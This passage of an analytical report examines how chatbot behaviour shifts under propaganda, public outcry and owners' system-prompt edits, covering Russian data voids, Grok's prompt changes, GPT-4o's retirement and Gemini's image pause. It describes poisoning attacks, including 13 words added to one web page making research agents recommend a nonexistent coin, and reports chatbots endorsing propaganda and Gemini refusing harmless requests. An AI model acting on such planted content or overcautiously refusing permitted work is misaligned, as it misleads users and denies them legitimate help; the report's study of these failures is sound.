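This is good evidence that millions of articles don't swamp a subject that reputable outlets cover well. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a network that invents a story nobody else has reported creates a data void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create such gaps artificially. There is also evidence of intent to manipulate chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from a Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency. The documents describe plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and for imitations of Wikipedia. At least three of the imitations went online before the hosting company blocked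 them. The documents don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

Data voids can close when publicity about a false story gives chatbots something better to cite. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest of two false claims from NewsGuard's tests (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both and linked to fact-checkers. This is good for users, but it means that a test using last year's falsehoods will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

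### Tests in 2026

Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, tested five AI models on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Most of the remaining answers discussed the subject without telling users that the source was under sanctions.

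A model that presents an invented atrocity as one side of a debate gets a fact wrong and also changes its norm for what is open to dispute. Alyukov and colleagues had also seen this in about a third of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the claim. Those answers presented the sites as part of "conflicting reports".

The Demos results are weak evidence about the best current chatbots. OpenAI objected that it had since retired the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, and that the model had never been the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral said that its raw model lacked features of its finished product.

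The Global Disinformation Index tested newer models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim. But repeating a claim can be harmless if the answer includes who made it and whether anyone has confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers, respectively.

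These rates are much higher than the academic study's 5% partly because GDI deliberately asked about data voids. Wording also matters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. According to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*, answers to neutral questions cited sources linked to the Russian state just over 10% of the time, compared with 25% for questions meant to elicit propaganda. None of these tests measures how often ordinary users get such answers. Measuring that would require developers to publish data on what people really ask, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

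An attacker may be able to influence a model by editing a single page instead of flooding a site with posts. The newsletter Indicator describes work at Cornell Tech on research agents, which read many pages before writing a report. The researchers found that these agents often rely on the same handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user words the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages made agents recommend products that don't exist, including a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. The edits changed product recommendations rather than norms, but an attacker could edit the same kind of page on a political subject.

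### Weighing what the search finds

The most obvious defence is to block bad sources, but developers differ in how much they block. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets, and three supplied full summaries with links, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). In some cases they did so after reading pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

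Blocking sites removes them from search results more reliably than it removes their claims from a model's answers. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim showed no clear change, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if the same claims appear elsewhere. Pravda sites copy their stories from other outlets, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to them in Wikipedia, which few developers would block.

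It would help more to weigh sources by their track record and to count the origins of a claim instead of the pages that repeat it. The seven results in the shopping centre example would then count as one anonymous post. Weighting also has a drawback, since the first person to report a real disaster may be a stranger with no track record. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn chatbots when a query falls into a data void, where there is little information to rely on.

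How a model words its answer matters as much as what it finds. GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer, Mistral said yes and cited the Russian Ministry of Defence without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry, added that every report it found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. Claude had read more Russian state sites than Mistral over the whole test, but in this answer it treated what they published as a claim by an interested party. Mistral sometimes did this too, but its answers over eight attempts ranged from stating the capture as fact to finding no evidence for it.

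A model can report that thousands of people on X are furious with a minister without adopting their angry tone or concluding that the minister is guilty. xAI's revised prompt moved towards this by telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from both the media and X users are biased. But that instruction treats a newspaper's reporters and an anonymous account as equally suspect, so it doesn't help the model decide between them.

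While events are still unfolding, a model's answers have to be specific about what is unconfirmed. A vague mention of conflicting reports treats a rumour as equal to a police statement, and a refusal leaves the user to sort through the rumours alone. For example, if the name of a suspect in a shooting is circulating but comes from a single anonymous post, a good answer would say so and add that the police have not named anyone, without repeating the name.

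## What content moderation shows about rules changed after outcries

Social media companies were changing their rules under public pressure long before chatbots were widely used. They apply these rules to users' posts rather than a model's responses, but they face a similar choice. When an incident makes a written standard look wrong, employees have to decide quickly whether to change it. Some of these decisions are many years old, so their later effects are easier to trace.

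### Shocks and exceptions

In *Public Platforms*, Ananny and Gillespie describe a cycle of shocks and exceptions. An incident exposes something about a platform that users find unacceptable. Users complain, journalists cover the complaints, and if the pressure lasts, the company makes an exception to its usual practice. Attention then moves elsewhere until the next incident.

Their main example is the taxi app Uber. When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, demand jumped and Uber's software raised fares, more than doubling many of them. Customers called this price gouging. On 1 November Uber suspended the increases and began paying its drivers twice their normal fee, at a reported cost of $100,000. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies, and it applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December, Uber charged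 people fleeing a hostage-taking in Sydney up to four times the normal fare. After another outcry, it removed the increase and offered refunds.

A company that makes an exception also has to decide when it applies. When a blizzard threatened New York soon after the agreement, Uber had to decide whether the storm was an emergency, and said it would apply the cap only if the authorities declared one. Ananny and Gillespie call exceptions "fractal" because each leads to smaller decisions that the company can also get wrong. They add that an exception can strengthen the rule it interrupts, since a cap during hurricanes implies that steep fares are acceptable the rest of the time.

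An outcry can rest on a moral argument. Uber's customers, for example, objected that a company shouldn't profit from people trying to reach safety. But an outcry usually concerns one company and one incident and fades once the company responds, so it is a poor way to govern anything for long.

### Whether bad press precedes new rules

Ananny and Gillespie argue from examples, but a team of political scientists and communication researchers later tested the connection statistically for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Using the Platform Governance Archive, a collection of platforms' policies hosted by the University of Bremen, they counted 252 substantial changes to terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines from 2007 to early 2021. Facebook made 126 of them, or about nine a year, and Twitter made 90. YouTube made 36, but the researchers did not track its community guidelines.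 Decode Democracy's *All Change No Fix* separately counted 321 policy changes across nine platforms, 110 of them at Facebook.

To measure press coverage, the researchers collected articles from 26 American and British outlets and kept the 19,560 that named one of the three companies in the headline. A classifier that was about 80% accurate marked 34% of them as negative. The researchers then added up each company's negative coverage and asked whether a larger total made a policy change more likely. They reset the total to zero after each change because they assumed that a new policy relieves the pressure.

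Each additional unit of negative coverage was associated with a 6% higher chance of a policy change at any given time. These increases compound, so ten additional units would be associated with a 79% higher chance (1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.79). The association was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and lasted until about week 32. Criticism of a company's policies was no more strongly associated with changes than criticism of anything else it did. Neutral and favourable coverage was associated with slightly fewer changes, so publicity alone doesn't explain the result.

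The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that bad press caused the policy changes. They checked for the reverse, that policy changes led to bad press, and found no sign of it over the following one to four weeks. But a serious data leak could produce both hostile articles and a new privacy policy, even if the articles had no influence on the company. The researchers also didn't consider the content of the changes, so a rule that fixed the fault critics had identified counted the same as an unrelated edit. They measured coverage with a delay of a week because they assumed companies need time to respond, so their result applies to sustained criticism and provides little evidence about reversals that take a day or two, as in the next two cases.

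### Facebook and the "Napalm girl" photograph

In 1972 a photographer photographed nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked down a road in Vietnam after a napalm attack. *Facebook Agrees to Reinstate Vietnam Photo After Censorship Backlash* (Ingram, 2016) describes how Facebook deleted the picture for child nudity after a Norwegian editor posted it in a series on war photography. The editor then posted an article in which Kim Phuc criticised the removal, and Facebook deleted that too and suspended his account. The newspaper *Aftenposten* put the photograph on its front page. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it herself, and Facebook removed her post as well. Facebook first defended the decision, but the next day, 9 September 2016, it agreed to reinstate the photograph.

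The original removal followed the moderators' training. Toh (2016), in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies*, reports that trainers had used this photograph to teach moderators what to delete, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented to the picture. A small group of executives overrode the rule. They were probably right, especially as Kim Phuc wanted people to see the photograph, but the rule had a serious purpose.

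The protesters also had unusual influence. A prime minister supported them, and their country's wealth fund owned 0.52% of Facebook, a stake worth about $1.54 billion according to Fortune (2016), although there is no evidence that the shareholding affected the decision. Most users had no such help, and Facebook didn't then allow appeals over individual posts. In the same month, it disabled the accounts of editors at two Palestinian publications. One publication said Facebook restored three of four accounts after an uproar. Facebook called the removals an error and denied that complaints had prompted the restoration.

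On 21 October, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016), in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, turned the exception for one photograph into a general policy. Facebook would begin allowing more posts that people found newsworthy, even if they broke its rules. In September 2019 Facebook (2019) extended this to politicians, whose speech it would treat as newsworthy "as a general rule". It has since dropped that presumption, but the newsworthiness exception survives. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* gives the number of times that Facebook's parent company has used it:

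| Year to 1 June | Exceptions | For politicians | Politicians' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | 19% |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 13% |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 45% |

Politicians now receive nearly half of the exceptions made under Facebook's newsworthiness policy, which began after Norwegians protested the removal of a picture of a child in a war. Voters may have good reason to see what politicians post, but the Norwegians weren't protesting for that. Facebook also makes very few exceptions for a company whose users were already making more than a million complaints a day in 2016. A few exceptions cover a phrase wherever it appears, but most cover a single post, so an ordinary user with a newsworthy picture has little chance of getting one.

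### Twitter's hacked-materials rule

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Twitter blocked links to it under a rule against hacked material. According to *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm* (Wagner, 2020), the hashtag #TwitterCensorship trended, and the next morning two Republican senators announced a vote on whether to subpoena Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Late that night Twitter announced that it would now remove hacked material only if the hackers or people working with them had posted it, and would label the rest.

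There was a good case for the change. The law professor Kate Klonick told Wagner that the old rule was mainly meant for material such as intimate images shared without consent, not news stories. Dorsey said that blocking the links had been wrong. Even under the new rule, a spokesman said, Twitter would still block the story because it contained email addresses. Twitter blocked the story for two days in all before restoring access, according to The Intercept (2022).

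The *Post*'s own account stayed locked for another two weeks, because Twitter did not normally undo penalties imposed under an old rule. On 30 October, Twitter changed that practice too. Axios' *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account* (2020) quotes Twitter's explanation that its policies were "living documents", which it would adjust after important feedback from the public. But The Washington Times (2020) reports that users could appeal an old penalty only if their account was "a driver of that change". Someone punished under the same rule without any publicity therefore could not have the penalty reviewed.

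DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked documents, had no comparable success. Earlier in 2020, Twitter had used the hacked-materials rule to ban the group's account and block links to its website after it released files from more than 200 American police departments. Gizmodo found that the ban and the block were both still in force after Twitter announced the new rule, and the links were still blocked nearly two and a half years after the block began. Twitter could perhaps have argued that DDoSecrets was working with hackers and so broke even the new rule, but it didn't answer questions from Gizmodo or a second outlet.

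Sources disagree about how long the new rule lasted. In September 2024 X (formerly Twitter) suspended the journalist Ken Klippenstein for sharing a dossier on the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance, allegedly taken by Iranian hackers. Axios' *X suspends journalist who shared leaked Vance docs* (2024) gives the hacked-materials policy as the reason. But an X spokesperson, quoted by Zeteo, said that the company had eventually dropped that policy because of the reaction to the laptop story, and that the suspension was over Vance's private information. Klippenstein objected that he had posted only a link, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). X's account of its own policy is probably more reliable. But the political sides had reversed since the laptop story, and a company with no settled rule can't easily show that it treats both sides alike.

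### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. It also loosened its hate speech rules worldwide with immediate effect, removing some protections for women, people of colour and transgender people. No single incident prompted the changes. Republicans had accused the company of censorship for years, Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the recent elections a cultural tipping point. Outsiders can't tell how much the pressure changed his mind and how much it gave him an occasion to do what he already wanted.

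The Oversight Board, an outside panel that Meta funds to review its moderation, said in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, without publishing any prior review of their effect on human rights. It asked the company to assess that effect and report on it every six months. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations, and the company did not restore the old rules in response to the criticism.

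Meta reported that its moderators and software made about half as many mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These increases are small, but the figures count only posts that break the current rules. An insult that Meta used to remove but now permits is no longer counted, even though its target still sees it. Campaigners lacked data from Meta, so they surveyed users, but users' impressions can't show how much abuse increased. Most of the harm probably fell on the people who lost protection, and nobody outside the company can say how large it was.

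Facebook's record gives little reason to expect any of its policies on public affairs to last. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how the company demoted media content in favour of posts from friends and family in 2018, further reduced civic content in 2021, and closed its News tab in 2024. A publisher or charity that built its audience under one policy had to rebuild it under the next.

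### Corrections for those who can cause an outcry

The best defence of these quick reversals is that some were right. Facebook had trained people to delete one of the most important photographs of the Vietnam War, and it would probably have continued without the protest. If companies never changed their rules under pressure, that mistake would have remained, and so would Twitter's block on a newspaper.

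But the pressure fixed the mistakes that famous or well-organised people had noticed. When Twitter admitted that its old rule was bad, it reopened the case that had embarrassed it rather than reviewing every penalty imposed under that rule. This showed future campaigners that publicity works better than an appeal. Rights groups had made a related point to Facebook in an October 2016 letter, which argued that the company had a moral duty to protect vulnerable people who use it to document injustice (Fortune, 2016). Few of those people can get a prime minister to take up their case.

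### How far the comparison with AI models goes

AI developers face many of the same pressures. Facebook gave its moderators a long rulebook and as little discretion as possible, but a few executives overrode the rules when a case became notorious. An employee who rewrites a system prompt because of a viral screenshot is doing much the same thing, and the new rule may fit few cases besides the one in the screenshot.

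The effects of such a rule are harder to contain in a model. Facebook could make an exception for one photograph, look for the copies it had deleted and put them back. If a developer tells a model to answer questions about overdoses directly, as in the father's example, the developer can't list the conversations this will affect, because most of them haven't happened yet. It also can't correct the bad answers people have already acted on.

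People also know when a platform has deleted their post, and can show it to a journalist. Someone whose chatbot has become slightly more sympathetic to one side of a war has no deleted post to show and probably doesn't know that it answered differently last week. Personalised social media feeds already make it hard for users to tell how widespread a fault is, as Ananny and Gillespie noticed, and private conversations with a chatbot make it much harder.

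Appeals are a less clear difference, since Facebook offered none for individual posts in 2016. But platforms can hear such appeals because they have a particular decision to review. A chatbot user can rephrase a question or try a competitor, which may produce a better answer but doesn't change the norm for everyone else.

Written policies are only a partial substitute. The Platform Governance Archive now also collects generative AI companies' policies, which is useful because the companies often don't display old versions. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined six romantic AI services and found that only Grok's let users read earlier terms of service. Several treated continued use as consent to new terms. Even a complete archive wouldn't record a norm that shifted because a developer trained the model on users' ratings, since that can happen without any change to a policy document.

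Models have an advantage over human moderators because outsiders can repeat tests on them. Nobody can show the same thousand posts to Facebook's moderators of 2016 and to their successors. With a model, researchers can put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers, until the developer retires the old one.

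## Developers who change a model after an outcry

After an outcry, a chatbot's developers can retrain the model, withdraw it, switch off one of its functions or edit its system prompt. They usually try the prompt first because it is the easiest to change. The chatbot's behavior then depends on which complaint someone in charge decided to act on and how well that person understood the fault.

### Why developers edit the system prompt first

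A developer can edit a system prompt in minutes at almost no cost, and the edit applies to every new conversation in the product. It can also reverse a norm. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's prompt for Claude first allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes within certain bounds, but within months prohibited graphic sexual or violent content.

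These edits accumulate. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when Drew Breunig read Claude's 17,000-word prompt in 2025, he found many "hotfixes", lines added to fix problems that appeared after release. Anthropic had added one to inform Claude that Donald Trump was president, which its training data was too old to include. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated versions of the official prompt for Claude Sonnet. Anthropic added and deleted an average of 1,319 words between versions, but the average net change in length was only 362 words. Much of each revision therefore replaced existing instructions.

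The effects of changing a system prompt are hard to foresee because the model receives the whole prompt with every question. Suppose a developer responds to a complaint about crime statistics by adding "do not defer to official sources". An employee checks that the answer about crime has changed, but nobody tests other topics. The model now also receives that instruction when a user asks about a measles vaccine or whether to leave before a hurricane.

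xAI had an extreme case of this on 14 May 2025. Someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X to direct a specific response on a political topic. According to Platformer, Grok then spent several hours raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about a baseball player's salary and the new name of a streaming service. Those replies were so irrelevant that users noticed at once. A smaller shift in answers about vaccines could go unnoticed for much longer.

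Careful testing would catch some of these effects, but Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of their prompts. Researchers also disagree about how much control a prompt gives. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) collects published claims, including that users can reshape an assistant just by editing its prompt and that they can't reliably predict the resulting behaviour. Both can be true, because users can easily change a model's answers but have much more difficulty changing only the ones they intend to.

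### Complaints that Grok's owner agreed with

Musk posts on X, where Grok answers in public, so anyone who dislikes one of its answers can complain to xAI's owner within seconds.

In February 2025, users discovered that an instruction in Grok's prompt stopped it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, the company blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's "white genocide" replies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

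Publication made the next changes easier to follow. In June, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an X user complained that Grok was too progressive. Grok had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that multiple studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July xAI had added the instructions described earlier on politically incorrect claims and media bias. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an update two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

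Musk made another promise soon after the release of Grok 4 on 9 July. A user had asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. "Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Already Raging at Grok 4*. "Will fix in the morning." eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that by the next morning Grok's answer had changed to low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises.

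Meanwhile, xAI kept changing the prompt. On 9 July, the day after Grok posted praise of Hitler, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. Neumann and colleagues found a similar line about politically incorrect claims back in the prompt for the "Ask Grok" function on 12 July. The Decoder dates the line's return to 15 July. The dates may differ because xAI keeps separate prompts for different products.

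### What the New York Times measured

The New York Times tested the effect of these edits with 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, a subject on which Musk had promised a fix. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok responded that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt in use by 6 July, it responded that data suggested "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

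By 11 July, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. But FlowingData also quotes a finding that answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. It is very unlikely that anyone at xAI wanted this leftward shift. Musk had said in February that what he considers "woke" content was hard to remove even from Grok because the internet contains so much of it, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*.

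The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the public version's slant came mainly from the prompt.

heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes that the first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this shift within days. The public outcry over those posts therefore affected Grok's politics for less time than the complaints Musk shared.

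### Who was steering

The X user who complained in June had very little power over Grok. The complaint mattered because Musk agreed with it. People complain about Grok from both sides, and on 8 July Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that users were accusing it of moving to the right. An owner who wants to change a model can nearly always find someone in the public asking for the same change. "We listened to users" is therefore a weak justification unless the company can also explain why it listened to those users and not others.

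Musk promised in public to change two answers, and both then changed in the direction he favoured. The sequence of complaint, promise and edit still doesn't prove that he ordered each change. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that Musk's role was unclear, and xAI may have planned some of the edits anyway. The fertility answer is weaker evidence than the 41 questions, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance.

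Musk's control over Grok was also crude. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticised Musk and his positions every day. An owner who edits a few sentences of a model's instructions can push its politics in a general direction within hours, but can't choose each answer.

### What a rebuilt version leaves out

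Running old prompts through the API is a good way to isolate their effect, because the rest of the set-up can stay the same. But it can't fully recreate what people saw on X in May or July. The public Grok also received the posts in a thread, and a code change outside the published prompt caused part of the trouble on 8 July. If xAI had changed the model's weights since May, the old prompt might also have had a different effect in the test than when it was live.

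A chatbot can give very different answers through its API and in its public product. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim moves from accepted ideas about evolution to the view that migration is genetic erosion, a conclusion mainstream biologists reject. In late October 2025, Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although xAI had announced no new version. The average score through the API was 24.8 in both periods, so a test that used only the API would have missed the change.

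By February 2026 the difference had reversed. A newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave the claim an average score of 75 through the API, while 13 of 15 attempts on the web returned a zero with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction, because versions of Grok that explained their reasoning gave moderate scores. The study covers only one pseudo-scientific claim. It also found smaller gaps for other companies' models, so the problem isn't confined to xAI.

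Outsiders can detect many changes without seeing a model's prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model general questions about politics or religion before and after a change to its prompt. They converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured the average similarity between the two sets. They then repeatedly shuffled the old and new answers together and split them into two groups. They counted the model as changed if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced groups at least as different as the real ones. In a test based on Grok 4's actual prompt, the method detected all 37 altered versions and wrongly flagged none of the 13 unaltered ones.

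The method can detect that answers have changed, but not why they changed or whether the change was an improvement. It would also need a stricter threshold for routine use, because checking 20 subjects every week with a 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm a week even if the model hadn't changed.

Outsiders may not be able to find out why a model changed, even when the change is obvious. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers from February 2026 with those of the later Grok 4.3. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and to the first message pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often, and its answers also differed markedly in content. Grok was the only system tested whose answers on gun control mirrored the position the user had earlier expressed on abortion. The study concludes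 that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced pressure from thousands of users over GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most people. During the launch event, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users objected within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o.

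By Sunday 10 August, Sam Altman had said that GPT-4o would return. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him admitting that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. People who had campaigned for GPT-4o because they confided in it could therefore lose it in those conversations.

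On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Protest on X rose to its highest level of the campaign, but this time the company kept to its date. It made one exception, letting business, enterprise and education customers use GPT-4o inside their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and that it had improved the personality of later models in response to the earlier protest. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be about 700,000 people. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI didn't say how many users its percentage referred to. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it, because most users didn't pay for ChatGPT and so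 didn't have the option. Even so, the campaign clearly represented a small share of all users.

### What the campaigners asked for

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the first protest, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users mourned the model as a friend with a name, and one said that losing it without notice had been a "huge blow" to a creative business.

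Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights (28%, compared with 15% of other posts). Among the 31 posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Part of this link may come from Lai's definition of rights language, which includes talk of choice and consent. But the link still suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model caused some of the anger, separately from any fault in GPT-5.

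A much larger study covers both protests. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. On average each author posted about ten times. Wu used a small OpenAI model to sort the posts and found explicit demands in 27,560 of them. A post could contain more than one demand, and these were the most common:

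| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves, such as switching models mid-chat | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying GPT-4o's users as deluded or addicted | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
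| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |

Fewer than one in five of these posts asked only for GPT-4o. A developer who judged the campaign by its hashtag would bring back the model and leave the most common demand unanswered. Wu hasn't yet checked the sorting of demands against human judgement, so the exact percentages may change, but the gap between the hashtag and the range of requests is too wide to be just a sorting error.

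Neither study can show what most ChatGPT users thought, since both collected posts with a hashtag that the campaign's supporters used. A study of Reddit by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard is a better guide because it included ordinary posts from before the change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts in ChatGPT forums rose from 20% in the month before GPT-5's release to 33% in the month after. Reddit users are also self-selected, but the rise is evidence of discontent beyond the hashtag.

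### Did later models lose their empathy?

Many campaigners said the newer models were colder. Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

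| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was clearly better at detecting danger, but also clearly more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

The average scores don't show how serious the missed crises were. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. GPT-4o scored higher on advice to someone having panic attacks, with 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64. If these results are right, bringing back GPT-4o gave users a model that they liked but that was more likely to miss a teenager in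 danger.

Several limitations make the results preliminary. No human experts checked the AI judge's scores. The scoring tool, EmpathyC, is a product of Michael Keeman's own company, although the Keemans disclose this and received no money from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it may behave differently. The conversations were scripted, so the simulated users never reacted to a reply that felt cold.

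The Keemans may not have tested the version of GPT-4o that people missed. They used the API, where, according to Wu, the latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI kept updating the ChatGPT version after that and never published a permanent copy of the updated model. A separate API version tracked those updates, but OpenAI withdrew it four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

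The campaigners may also have noticed a real change but misnamed it. A score for recognising and validating feelings might not measure a familiar tone, and OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The Keemans suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered its occasional brilliant ones. That is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and nobody campaigned for it. The Keemans attribute this to o4-mini having fewer ordinary users, but their test can't confirm that explanation.

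### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew people of colour when they asked for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Complaints spread on X, with Musk among the critics, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes the next day. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. The critics were therefore right about the pictures. Some also accused Google of wanting to erase white people from history, which the pictures alone couldn't prove.

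Pausing a function stops the bad output without committing the company to an untested norm, as an overnight edit to the prompt would. But it also takes the function away from everyone who was using it without trouble. Google first hoped to restore the function within weeks, but the replacement came in late August 2024, with a new image model called Imagen 3, and went to paying users first. Google excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, images of children, and very violent or sexual scenes, so the new norms covered much more than the historical errors that had caused the outcry.

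### When officials complain

In the same week as the Gemini pause, India's junior minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on X that Gemini's answer to a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist broke Indian law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue. Unlike a user who posts the same complaint, a minister can threaten a company's business in the country, which gives the company a reason to change the answer even if it was fair.

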